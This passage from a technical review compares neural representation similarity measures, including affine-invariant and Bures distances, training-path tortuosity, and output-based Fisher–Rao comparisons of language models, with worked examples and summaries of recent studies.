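where the λs are the eigenvalues of K⁻¹L. MSA can use the same formula for metrics at a single input, but here each matrix describes a whole representation.

In the stretched-square example, the 4 × 4 Gram matrices of networks A and B are zero except along two directions, one for each coordinate of the square. Keeping only those directions and dividing by the number of inputs leaves two diagonal matrices:

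$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

These happen to equal the two networks' pullback metrics in the MSA example, so the affine-invariant distance is again log 9, or 2.20.

As with principal distortions, this is a Fisher–Rao distance between Gaussians, up to a constant. To see why, suppose that each unit's list of activations, with one entry per input, is a random sample from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The Gram matrix, divided by the number of units, then estimates the covariance of that distribution. For a single variable with variance s, the Fisher information about s is 1/(2s²), so a small step has length |ds|/(√2 s), and the distance from s₁ to s₂ is |log(s₂/s₁)|/√2. For independent variables, the squared distances add up, which gives

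$$d_{\mathrm{FR}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,d_{\mathrm{AI}}.$$

For A and B this is 1.55. The relation also holds for matrices that are not diagonal, because for any two positive definite matrices there is an invertible change of variables that makes both diagonal, and neither distance depends on the choice of variables.

The Gaussian here describes a population of units, not the network's output distribution, so this Fisher–Rao distance does not measure differences in behaviour.

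The name "affine-invariant" can also mislead, because the distance is not invariant to a separate linear map of each network's units. A and B differ only by such a map, and they are 2.20 apart. The distance does stay the same if one replaces every input's activation vector with a fixed mixture of all the inputs' vectors, using the same invertible mixture in both networks. Shahbazi and colleagues consider this invariance useful in neuroscience, where a later neuron might mix the signals from two brain regions in the same way.

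### The Bures distance

In quantum information theory, the Bures distance measures how easily an experimenter can distinguish two quantum states. Its formula is

$$d_B(K,L)^2=\mathrm{tr}\,K+\mathrm{tr}\,L-2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K^{1/2}LK^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

For diagonal matrices, the squared Bures distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the diagonal entries. In the example it is (3 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 4, so the Bures distance is 2.

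Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) prove in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that the Bures distance between two centred Gram matrices equals the Procrustes distance between the activations. In the Bures formula, the traces of K and L are the squared norms of X and Y, and the last trace is the sum of the singular values of K<sup>1/2</sup>L<sup>1/2</sup>. X and K<sup>1/2</sup> differ only by a rotation (after adding columns of zeros if necessary), as do Y and L<sup>1/2</sup>, so this sum equals ‖XᵀY‖<sub>*</sub>, the nuclear norm in the Procrustes formula. With the original Gram matrices, the Bures distance between A and B is 4, the same as the Procrustes distance found earlier. Dividing both matrices by the number of inputs, four, halves the distance to 2.

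Dividing the last trace by the square root of tr K · tr L gives the normalised Bures similarity, which equals the Procrustes cosine (0.89 for A and B). The theorem also extends both measures to networks of different sizes, because their Gram matrices have the same size. Williams and colleagues had padded the smaller representation with zeros or reduced the larger one before comparing them.

The Bures distance is also the Wasserstein distance between the two zero-mean Gaussians whose covariances are K and L. It measures how far probability must move to turn one Gaussian into the other, whereas the affine-invariant distance measures how easily samples can distinguish them. The two geometries also give different midpoints between K and L. The first entry of the midpoint is 5 along a straight line, 4 under the Bures distance and 3 under the affine-invariant distance.

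### What changes when these distances replace CKA?

The distances differ most in how they treat directions of small variance. The table compares network A with networks that multiply the first axis by different factors:

| Factor on the first axis | Affine-invariant distance | Bures distance | Normalised Bures similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 1/3 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
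| 1/1000 | 13.8 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As the first axis shrinks to zero, the affine-invariant distance grows without limit, while the Bures distance approaches 1. The affine-invariant distance can therefore reveal differences in low-variance directions that barely affect CKA, but it can also magnify noise there. If one Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue where the other does not, the affine-invariant distance between them is infinite. This happens easily when there are more inputs than units.

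Damping both matrices keeps the distance finite. In the last row, adding 0.05 times the identity reduces the distance from 13.8 to 3.04, and adding 0.1 times reduces it to 2.40. The score then depends heavily on how much damping the researcher chooses.

Replacing CKA with the normalised Bures similarity is less drastic, but the two can still disagree. Harvey and colleagues show that they obey

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_Kr_L}}\;\le\;\mathrm{NBS}^2\;\le\;\min(r_K,r_L)\,\mathrm{CKA},$$

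where NBS is the normalised Bures similarity and the rs are the ranks of the Gram matrices. With ranks in the hundreds, these bounds allow almost any combination of scores. For random 10 × 10 matrices, the two scores sometimes differed by a factor of two or three.

The choice of distance can also change which representations are closest. Shahbazi and colleagues give an example with three 2 × 2 matrices. The first is closer to the third by straight-line distance (0.3, compared with 0.4 to the second), but closer to the second by affine-invariant distance (0.75, compared with 1.40 to the third).

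To test whether this helps, they repeated the layer-matching experiment of Kornblith and colleagues on ten copies of a ten-layer image network. To imitate a neuroscience experiment, they used only ten images at a time, one from each class, and averaged the results over 100 such sets. The affine-invariant distance identified corresponding layers significantly more often than CKA did. However, this test puts CKA at a disadvantage, because its usual formula is strongly biased when there are few inputs. In simulations of two brain regions with a nonlinear connection, the affine-invariant distance was also best when there were few inputs relative to units, but another measure, distance correlation, was best when there were many. These results support using the affine-invariant distance mainly for small sets of inputs.

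A distance also has no fixed value that indicates two representations are unrelated, as zero does for a correlation. Shahbazi and colleagues estimate such a value by shuffling the input labels of one matrix and recomputing the distance many times. *Riemannian Distances*, part of the documentation for the RSA software package rsatoolbox, describes the measure as stable but somewhat slower to compute. The package reports the negative of the distance, so a perfect match scores 0 and anything else scores lower.

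### Layers as steps along a path

When each representation is a point, the layers of a network form a path from its input to its output. Lange, Kwok and colleagues studied these paths in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022), using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They summarised each layer by its Gram matrix for 1,000 test images and mainly used the arccosine of CKA as the distance. They took the raw pixels as the starting point and the correct labels as the target.

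The path turned by about 90 degrees at almost every step, and it was slightly straighter before training than after. They had expected training to straighten it, because every layer should help move the representation towards the labels. For every 0.1 radians a step moved towards the target, it moved about 0.3 radians in a perpendicular direction. Only the later layers pointed noticeably towards the labels. The paths were also indirect under the affine-invariant distance and under shape metrics related to Procrustes distance.

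These turns do not show that the networks compute inefficiently. A single layer has far fewer parameters than the space of Gram matrices has dimensions, so it may be unable to follow the shortest path. Lange and colleagues also suggest that their distances may not reflect how hard it is to compute one representation from another.

The comparison between networks was clearer. Residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, followed roughly the same path whatever their width or depth, and deeper networks divided the path into smaller steps. VGG networks, which lack these additions, progressed at a rate that depended more on the absolute number of layers. These results agree with the earlier CKA study of wide and deep networks, and add the direction and size of each step.

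### Training runs in the space of predictions

Training also traces a path, with one point for each checkpoint, or saved version, of a network. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023; published in PNAS in 2024), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues followed such paths through networks' predictions instead of their activations. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, random starting weights and other settings, and obtained 151,407 checkpoints.

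Each checkpoint assigns a probability distribution over the ten classes to each of the N training images. They measured the distance between two checkpoints by

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)}.$$

The logarithm matters because there are so many images. Two checkpoints whose predictions overlap by 0.99 on every image have a joint overlap of 0.99<sup>N</sup>, which is almost zero for 50,000 images. Without the logarithm, a distance based on the joint overlap would make nearly all checkpoints look equally far apart.

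The predictions could vary in 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the pairwise distances, and 50 captured 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet with 792 checkpoints, three dimensions captured 84%. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller networks of similar architecture, but moved along it faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path when trained on correct labels.

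Some similarity is unavoidable on the training images. Most networks begin by giving every class about the same probability, and networks that fit the labels finish with nearly identical predictions. The route they share between this start and end is more informative, especially because no network followed the geodesic. Along the geodesic, the predictions for all images would improve at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks depart from it because they learn easy images before confusing ones.

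Test images provide a stronger check, since networks' predictions on them need not agree. Three dimensions still captured 63% of the structure on these images, but different architectures followed more distinct paths. Architecture was the main source of differences between paths on both sets of images, followed by the optimiser and its batch size. Networks of the same architecture made similar mistakes. These results don't show whether their hidden layers also followed similar paths.

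### How a hidden layer's sensitivity changes in training

Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, builds on both studies by following one hidden layer through training. The layer's centred activations H at each checkpoint give a covariance matrix, which Krishnagopal divides by its trace:

$$\rho=\frac{H^\top H}{\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H)}.$$

The eigenvalues of ρ add up to 1 and give the share of the layer's variance in each principal direction. The Bures distance between two such matrices measures how much the representation has changed.

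For small changes, the Bures distance has a local form called quantum Fisher information. No quantum physics is involved, but the mathematics is the same because ρ has the form of the matrix that describes a quantum state. Suppose that φ describes controlled changes to the inputs, such as making every object slightly larger. If ρ has eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors vᵢ, then

$$d_B^2\big(\rho(\phi),\rho(\phi+d\phi)\big)\approx\tfrac14\,d\phi^\top F\,d\phi,\qquad F_{ab}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{2}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\Big(v_i^\top\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\phi_a}v_j\Big)\Big(v_i^\top\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\phi_b}v_j\Big).$$

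If the eigenvectors stay fixed and only the variance shares change, this reduces to Σ dλᵢ²/λᵢ, which is ordinary Fisher information with variance shares in place of probabilities. The remaining terms measure how the eigenvectors rotate. F therefore describes how a change to all the inputs alters the layer's pattern of variation, whereas a pullback metric describes the effect of changing one input.

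The first experiment used inputs with eight random coordinates. The signs of the first two determined which of four classes an input belonged to, and the other six were irrelevant. Krishnagopal stretched each coordinate slightly, measured the effect on ρ, and calculated the share of the total sensitivity due to the first two, (F₁₁ + F₂₂)/tr F. Equal sensitivity to all eight coordinates would give 0.25. The average share over ten networks rose from 0.22 before training to 0.93 afterwards.

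A simpler baseline, which uses the Jacobian to measure how far the activations move, gave 0.84 after training, so most of the effect is visible without quantum Fisher information. A measure based on the gradient of the training loss gave 0.997 but, unlike the other two, it requires the correct labels.

A second experiment kept the images the same and changed only the task. Krishnagopal trained networks to classify drawings of a heart by size, horizontal position or vertical position. The share of sensitivity due to the property being classified was 1.00 for size, 0.72 for horizontal position and 0.73 for vertical position. The measure therefore depends on what the network has learned to predict, not only on what varies in the images.

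### Do harder computations take less direct paths?

To describe the whole path through training, Krishnagopal divides its length by the distance between its endpoints:

$$\tau=\frac{\sum_k d_B(\rho_k,\rho_{k+1})}{d_B(\rho_0,\rho_{\mathrm{final}})}.$$

This ratio, the tortuosity, is 1 for a direct path and larger for a path that turns or doubles back. The main prediction was that tortuosity would rise with the number of input factors a network has to combine.

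In one set of tasks, networks identified the signs of the first one to four of ten random coordinates. Each extra coordinate doubled the number of classes, which could itself have affected the path. Krishnagopal therefore added parity tasks, which ask only whether the number of positive coordinates is odd or even and so always have two classes. The mean tortuosities were:

| Coordinates to combine | Signs, 180 epochs | Parity, stopped at 75% accuracy | Parity, 20 updates | Parity, 300 updates |
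|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 4.18 | 1.97 | 5.14 |

Stopping the networks at the same accuracy is an imperfect control because they train for very different lengths of time. The one-coordinate networks reached 75% accuracy after about two epochs, and the four-coordinate ones after about 175. A path with a single step has a tortuosity of exactly 1, so very short runs automatically have low tortuosity. Training for a fixed number of updates avoids this problem but leaves the networks at different levels of accuracy. The trend appears under both controls, so neither training time nor accuracy alone explains it.

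The trend also held when Krishnagopal used only every twentieth checkpoint, and it appeared in small convolutional networks. On parity tasks with one, two and three properties of drawn shapes, tortuosity rose from 3.0 to 4.9 to 7.1. On tasks that combined CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, it rose from 1.5 to 4.4 to 8.1.

This result also appeared with two other distances. On the sign tasks, tortuosity rose at every step in all ten repetitions with the Bures distance, in nine with a distance based on CKA, and in eight with the straight-line distance between matrices. Krishnagopal prefers the Bures distance because it connects the path to quantum Fisher information.

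### Does the path predict later change?

Two networks might reach similar representations by different routes, and the route could contain information that the endpoint does not. Krishnagopal tested this on 120 new runs of the sign tasks, 30 for each number of coordinates. Each network trained for 180 epochs and then for another 30, and its drift was the Bures distance between its representations at epochs 180 and 210. In a separate test, Krishnagopal made small random changes to the weights and measured how far the representation moved.

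Among networks trained on the same task, an increase of one standard deviation in the tortuosity of a network's path went with an increase of 0.87 standard deviations in drift (p = 0.0009). For the random changes to the weights, the corresponding figure was 0.51 (p = 0.0002). The distance between the start and end of training predicted neither result (p = 0.885 and 0.325).

This suggests that a network's history can help predict its stability, but the drift result may have a simpler explanation. A representation that is still moving quickly at epoch 180 tends to have a longer path behind it and to move further in the next 30 epochs. The analysis controls for the task but not for recent speed. Comparing tortuosity with the distance covered in the last few epochs would show whether the earlier path improves the prediction. The test with random changes to the weights is less open to this objection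 because it involves no further training.

Krishnagopal also changed the paths directly, using an optimiser that penalises updates according to how far they move the representation. In networks with only 24 adjustable parameters, this reduced tortuosity by 29% compared with Adam, a standard optimiser, at similar accuracy. But it took more updates and was not significantly better than an existing method based on the Fisher information of the outputs. The experiment did not test whether a more direct path makes the final representation more stable.

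### Small networks and shared units

All of Krishnagopal's networks are small. In the main experiments, the layer Krishnagopal follows has only 24 or 32 units, and the CIFAR-10 tasks have five repetitions. Whether the same patterns appear in large image or language models is unknown.

A more basic limit is that the Bures distance between two networks' matrices assumes that their units correspond, because ρ has one row and one column per unit. This assumption is reasonable for checkpoints of one network, but not for networks trained separately. For example, ρ for network B has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and swapping B's two units reverses these numbers. The Bures distance between the two versions of B is 0.89, although they differ only in the order of their units. This is larger than the distance between A and B, which is 0.46.

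Tortuosity avoids part of this problem because it compares a network only with itself. Applying the same rotation or reordering to every checkpoint does not change the tortuosity. Krishnagopal rescaled individual units by factors between 0.5 and 2 and adjusted the next layer to keep the outputs the same. This changed the average tortuosity by 2.4%. Two networks' tortuosities can therefore be compared as single numbers, but similar values do not mean that their representations took similar paths.

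A researcher can compare the positions of separately trained networks using their Gram matrices, whose rows correspond because the inputs are the same. The Bures distance between these matrices is zero for B and its reordered copy. But Harvey and colleagues proved that this distance equals the Procrustes distance, so it doesn't provide a new score.

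## Do language models agree more in their outputs than in their activations?

A language model gives a next-token distribution for each context (the text so far). In *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024) used Fisher–Rao distances between distributions from the same model to estimate that natural language has a dimension of about 6.5. The main direct comparison of outputs with activations is *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, which Dario Picozzi of University College London released in September 2026.

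### One table of distances per model

The method is RSA applied to outputs. The researcher gives both models the same contexts and, for every pair of contexts, computes the Fisher–Rao distance between each model's two next-token distributions. The researcher then compares the two models' sets of distances using Spearman's rank correlation.

Suppose that the next token can only be "yes" or "no". After three contexts, model A gives "yes" probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and model B gives 0.4, 0.8 and 0.95. The distances are:

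| Pair of contexts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| first and third | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| second and third | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Both models put the pairs in the same order, so their rank agreement is 1, although their probabilities differ in every context.

Each distance compares two outputs of the same model, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary. If model B's tokens were "oui" and "non", its table would be the same. The calculation doesn't use the activations, so the models can also have any architecture and any number of units.

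This freedom means the comparison can miss disagreements between models. If model B gave "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, its table would not change, so it would still agree perfectly with model A, even though it would strongly prefer the opposite answer in the second and third contexts. Klabunde and colleagues warned of this problem with measures that ignore the order of the output columns.

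*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. It represents each of 552 models as a list of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the same responses to the same prompts. The squared distance between two lists approximates the average KL divergence between the models. Two models with opposite preferences would be far apart, whatever tokens they use. But this distance measures how much the models' predictions differ, not whether the models treat the same contexts as similar.

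### Ten models on the same sentences

Picozzi compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They included Transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks, and they came from seven training pipelines and used four tokenizers. The main contexts were the first 8 to 20 words of 200 Wikipedia sentences, which give up to 19,900 pairwise distances per model. The activation tables contained cosine distances between hidden states.

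Across 29 pairs of language models from different families with different tokenizers, the mean rank agreement was 0.88 for outputs, 0.62 for middle-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. Outputs agreed more than activations from either layer in every pair.

Because the tokenizers differ, Picozzi also converted each output into a distribution over the first byte (roughly, the first character) of the following text. Across 21 pairs drawn from eight of the models, agreement was 0.91 for bytes and 0.90 for tokens, so the result doesn't depend on how the models divide text. But the first byte is a coarse outcome, because many words begin with the same letter and the byte after a complete word may be only a space.

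### What do the shared distances contain?

Two contexts are close in output geometry if similar tokens can follow them, even if the contexts are about different things. For example, a plural noun is likely after "one of the" whether the text is about birds or taxes.

Picozzi averaged the models' ranked tables into a consensus and compared it with distances from a sentence encoder, a network that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The correlation was 0.04 on the Wikipedia contexts. On 120 prompts that ask for a fact, where the next token is the answer, it was 0.44, which fell to 0.23 after controlling for similar wording. The models' high agreement on ordinary text therefore mostly does not reflect the overall meaning of the contexts.

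The shared distances contain information about topic. In another test, Picozzi described each prompt by its Fisher–Rao distances to 40 anchor prompts, as in relative representations, and trained a classifier to identify its topic from eight options. The classifier was correct on 72% of new prompts in the same model and 66% in other models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When it used only the part of each table that the consensus does not explain, accuracy was 41% within a model and 9% across models.

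Some of what transfers may be wording, because the prompts on each topic come from a template. The test also doesn't show that outputs transfer better than activations. That would require training the same classifier on distances between hidden states. Yu and colleagues found that descriptions based on cosine similarities between activations can transfer too.

### How much agreement follows from accuracy?

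Models that predict the same text well have to agree to some extent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly. They will agree on at least 81% of the questions by chance, so high agreement is not in itself evidence of deeper similarity.

Picozzi proves a related result for distance tables. Let $d_A(x,y)$ be the straight-line distance between the square roots of model A's probabilities after contexts x and y. This orders the pairs exactly as the Fisher–Rao distance does, because a longer arc on the sphere has a longer chord. Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the average KL divergence from the true distribution of the next token to the model's prediction. Then

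$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d_A-d_B)^2\big]\;\le\;4(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B).$$

As two models approach perfect prediction, their tables must converge to the same table. Picozzi presents this as an advantage of output geometry, because the convergence comes from learning the language rather than from the choice of similarity measure. It also means that some agreement between models is to be expected.

For real models, though, the bound is too loose to explain a score of 0.88. If both values of ε were 0.1, it would allow a typical difference of 0.89 between distances that cannot exceed 1.41. A comparison of four small models with the 6.9-billion-parameter model of the same family, Pythia, shows how agreement varies in practice:

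| Parameters of the smaller model | Typical difference in predictions | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 410 million | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.35 | 0.93 |

The middle column gives the median distance between the square roots of the two models' probabilities in the same context. For comparison, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 in the two-outcome example are 0.46 apart, so the distances in this column are large. Agreement rises as the models' predictions become more alike, but even the 70-million-parameter model scores 0.78.

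The tables can agree so well because most disagreements between models barely affect them. Suppose two models differ on whether "sofa" or "couch" is more likely after "She sat on the". This doesn't change how far that context is from one about tax law, where both words are improbable. A disagreement changes the distance between two contexts only if it involves tokens that are likely in both. Picozzi found that, among the better-trained pairs of models, the overlap between contexts changed only 2–3% as much as in the worst case.

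The score of 0.88 therefore adds information beyond the models' accuracy, because two equally accurate models could have disagreed in ways that rearranged their tables, and these models did not. But the score is insensitive to many differences in what the models predict. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models* (2025) measured such differences directly, using the KL divergence between copies of a model trained with different random seeds. The copies converged sharply early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. The smaller models never completed this last phase.

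Agreement can also come from shared mistakes. If three models had independent errors of equal size, the models would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine of each angle would be 0.5. Picozzi measured 0.57 for a Transformer, a state-space model and a recurrent network that had learned from the same text. But this test cannot detect an error common to all three, because it uses only the differences between models, and subtracting one model from another cancels the common error.

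Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found that, for a given input, text generated by Pythia, GPT-Neo and OLMo models consistently varies less than their training data. Models from these families could therefore agree partly because they depart from the training text in the same way.

### What do the controls settle?

Neither similar spelling among the contexts nor simple word counts are enough to explain the agreement between the tables. Picozzi controlled for spelling and, separately, for the distances of the best n-gram model. An n-gram model predicts a word from how often it follows the preceding few words in a corpus. At least 98% of the agreement remained after either control.

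A stronger predictor explains much more of the agreement between two language models. Controlling for the distance table of a third model removed 7% of the agreement when the third model had 70 million parameters, and 54% when it had 2.8 billion. Models with 7 billion parameters from other families removed 41–42%. This is consistent with the models learning a common structure that n-grams miss, but the third model can also have the same errors as the other two. Separating common structure from shared errors would require the true distribution, which is unknown for natural text.

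For the permutation control, Picozzi shuffled the contexts of one model 200 times for each pair. The average rank agreement fell to 0.001, so unrelated tables do not produce high scores. CKA on middle layers still averaged 0.32 after shuffling. Subtracting the chance level left 99% of the output agreement, but only 74% of the CKA score. The control rules out a statistical artefact in the 0.88 agreement. It doesn't test whether the models agree more than we would expect from their accuracy, because shuffling destroys any relation between the tables, including any that comes from accurate prediction.

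### Changing the language and changing the architecture

In an artificial language, the researcher knows the true distribution. Picozzi created eight pairs of languages, each with 64 contexts and 64 possible outcomes. The two languages in a pair had the same token frequencies and were equally hard to predict, but differed in which contexts resembled each other. Picozzi trained a Transformer and two kinds of recurrent network, each in two sizes, on every language.

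Changing the language moved the networks' distance tables by more than 99% of the true squared difference between the two languages. The tables barely changed when only the architecture was different. In all eight pairs, the networks' tables were closer to their own language's tables than to the other language's.

This is good evidence that the language determines the output geometry, at least when networks learn it almost perfectly. But Picozzi required every network to reach a high accuracy, and by the bound above, networks that accurate must have tables closer to their own language's than to the other's. The experiment shows that three architectures can reach this accuracy and that the language then determines the output geometry almost completely. It tells us less about natural text, where models are further from the true distribution. Comparing the hidden layers of the same networks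 would show whether activation geometry also follows the language or depends more on the architecture.

### Human word choices

If the shared geometry comes from language, models should also resemble the people who use it. Picozzi used a sentence encoder to compare volunteers' completions of 512 unfinished sentences with completions sampled from Pythia models of six sizes. The mean squared distance between the human and model completions fell from 0.34 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.30 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. On five stories with 64,000 human responses, it fell from 0.23 to 0.20. But part of this trend may reflect form instead of meaning, since larger models were also closer to people when the comparison used only spelling.

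Picozzi used a third dataset to compare human and model probabilities. After sorting possible next words into 65 groups, Picozzi found the four main directions in which each model's log-probabilities varied between contexts. In all seven model families, these directions captured much more of the variation in human responses than random directions did. But the models' predictions could not reproduce the full human distributions. So people and models make some of the same broad distinctions between contexts, but can still give quite different probabilities to particular words.

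### Are the two scores on an equal footing?

The scores of 0.88 and 0.61 are not fully comparable. A language model computes its output directly from its last hidden state, so the last-layer score and the output score describe almost the same information, and most of the gap between them must come from how each score measures distance. Unlike Fisher–Rao distance, cosine distance counts differences along directions in the hidden state that barely affect the prediction.

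*Prompt Geometry* (2026) found a similar difference within single models. For 10,200 prompts to a bank's chatbot, Euclidean distances between the prompts' embeddings had a rank correlation with the divergence between outputs of only 0.21 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.15 in GPT-2 Small. The correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.91 when distances were measured along a straight path using the Fisher metric pulled back to the embeddings. If Euclidean distances correspond this weakly to differences in a model's own outputs, low agreement between two models' activation distances may partly reflect differences that neither model uses for prediction.

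The gap also depends on the measure of agreement. On 160 prompts built from templates, Picozzi compared outputs with middle layers in three ways:

| Measure of agreement | Outputs | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Outputs score higher than activations each time, but under CKA the difference is only 0.04. Using the Fisher metric affects agreement less than comparing outputs instead of activations. In a separate comparison, output agreement was 0.95 with Fisher–Rao distance and still 0.89 with Euclidean distance between probabilities.

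Activation scores also change under invertible linear maps that don't change the outputs. When Picozzi applied strong random maps of this kind to the hidden states, agreement between the cosine tables fell by up to 28%. The coordinates of two trained models could differ by such a map, in which case 0.62 understates how much the models share. A measure invariant to all such maps would be no better, because these models have more units per layer than there are contexts, and Kornblith and colleagues showed that such measures fail in that case.

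A simpler correction, subtracting the average hidden state, might raise the activation scores. Picozzi compared the vectors that models use to turn hidden states into token scores and found that a direction common to all the vectors dominated the cosines. Subtracting the average vector raised agreement between families from 0.50 to 0.89. Hidden states can also have a dominant direction, and repeating the main comparison after centring them would show how much of the gap it explains. Pulling the Fisher metric back to the hidden layer would not help, because distances there would then approximate the distances between outputs.

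Other evidence suggests that activations have more in common than a score of 0.62 implies. In Picozzi's own results, cosine distances between 100 concrete concepts in the last hidden states of two language models had a rank correlation of 0.39 with distances in DINOv2, a vision network trained without language. After controlling for how often the concepts occur together in text, 84% of this relation remained.

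In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can use another's activations. They gave a model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with a second model's hidden state at "France", which they had rotated and scaled by a single factor. If the transfer works, the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris". Across 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the same model. Maps more flexible than rotation and scaling rarely did better.

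Such a map cannot reshape a representation, so the two models must arrange these hidden states in similar ways. The test covers only the subjects of factual statements, not the ends of ordinary sentence fragments, and a transferred state can produce the right answer without being an exact match. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that activation geometry is mostly particular to each model.

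### Size and replication

Picozzi tested no frontier models, and the gap between output agreement and activation similarity may change with model size. In pairs of models from different families, output agreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.89 as the models grew, while the raw CKA score between middle layers rose from 0.35 to 0.73. Part of that rise comes from the chance baseline, which also grows with the number of units, but the activations of larger models may really be more alike. Outsiders would find it difficult to extend the comparison to frontier models because the method requires a model's full next-token distribution, which companies do not usually provide for their most capable models.

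By early December 2026, nobody had published a replication or a reply. Picozzi's models and texts are public, and the analysis code is available on request.

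## Does agreement in outputs show that the insides agree?

Two language models can have very similar output geometries while their activations look much less alike. When two models' outputs are identical, there is an exact result for how their last hidden layers are related, but it does not extend to outputs that are only close in KL divergence.

### Identical outputs

Suppose a model turns an input x into an embedding f(x), which is its activation vector in a last hidden layer of M units. It also has an unembedding g(y) for each label or token y, a vector of the same length. The logit of y is the inner product of the two vectors, so the softmax gives

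$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a large family of such models is identifiable up to a linear map. If two models give the same distribution for every input, their embeddings are linearly equivalent. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out a short proof. Choose any label y₀ as a reference. In the ratio of p(y | x) to p(y₀ | x), the denominators cancel, so two models with equal outputs satisfy

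$$f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)^\top\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$

Now choose M labels whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. The other model's differences for the same labels form L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input, and therefore

$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=L^{-\top}L'^\top.$$

The proof requires a diversity condition, which is that the unembedding differences span all M dimensions and the embeddings do too. This makes A invertible. The condition can hold only if the model has more labels than units in its last hidden layer. Language models usually do, such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer units. A classifier with ten classes and 512 units cannot meet the condition, so two such classifiers with identical outputs could differ in any way along the directions that do not affect the output.

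Even when the theorem applies, linear equivalence is a weak kind of agreement. Networks A and B from the stretched-square example are linearly equivalent, but their CKA is 0.78, and other linearly equivalent pairs can score much lower. If one network maps the four corners of the square to (±1, ±0.1) and another maps them to (±0.1, ±1), a linear map turns one representation into the other, but their CKA is 0.02. Identical outputs therefore guarantee a perfect score only under measures such as CCA that are invariant to every invertible linear map.

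The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. According to Nielsen and colleagues, extending it to earlier layers is an open problem.

### Nearly identical outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so in practice we need to know whether similar outputs imply nearly equivalent embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between the outputs does not guarantee this. They start with a model whose unembeddings all have length ρ, and in which each input's embedding points more towards one label's unembedding than towards any other. They build a second model by permuting the unembeddings among the labels and moving each group of embeddings along with its label, so every input keeps the same most likely label. As ρ grows, the probability of that label approaches 1 in both models, so the KL divergence approaches zero. The embeddings do not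 depend on ρ, so the difference between the two models' embeddings does not shrink.

Five classes on a circle make a simple example. In one model, classes 1 to 5 lie in order around the circle, 72 degrees apart, so joining them in order draws a pentagon. In the other, each class lies 144 degrees from the one before, so joining them draws a five-pointed star. Each embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's unembedding. All canonical correlations between the two sets of embeddings are zero, and so is their linear CKA, whatever the value of ρ:

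| ρ | Probability of the correct class | KL divergence | Distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 13.4 |
| 12 | 0.9995 | 0.0067 | 26.8 |
| 18 | 0.99999 | 0.00016 | 40.2 |

The models differ in which wrong answers they make most probable. When ρ is 12 and the input belongs to class 1, the pentagon model gives class 2 a probability of 0.00025, and the star model gives it 0.0000000004. KL divergence weights each difference in log-probability by the probability, so this difference barely affects it. But the arrangement of the embeddings can matter for other uses. A linear classifier can separate classes 1 and 2 from the rest in the pentagon model but not in the star model, where class 4 lies between them.

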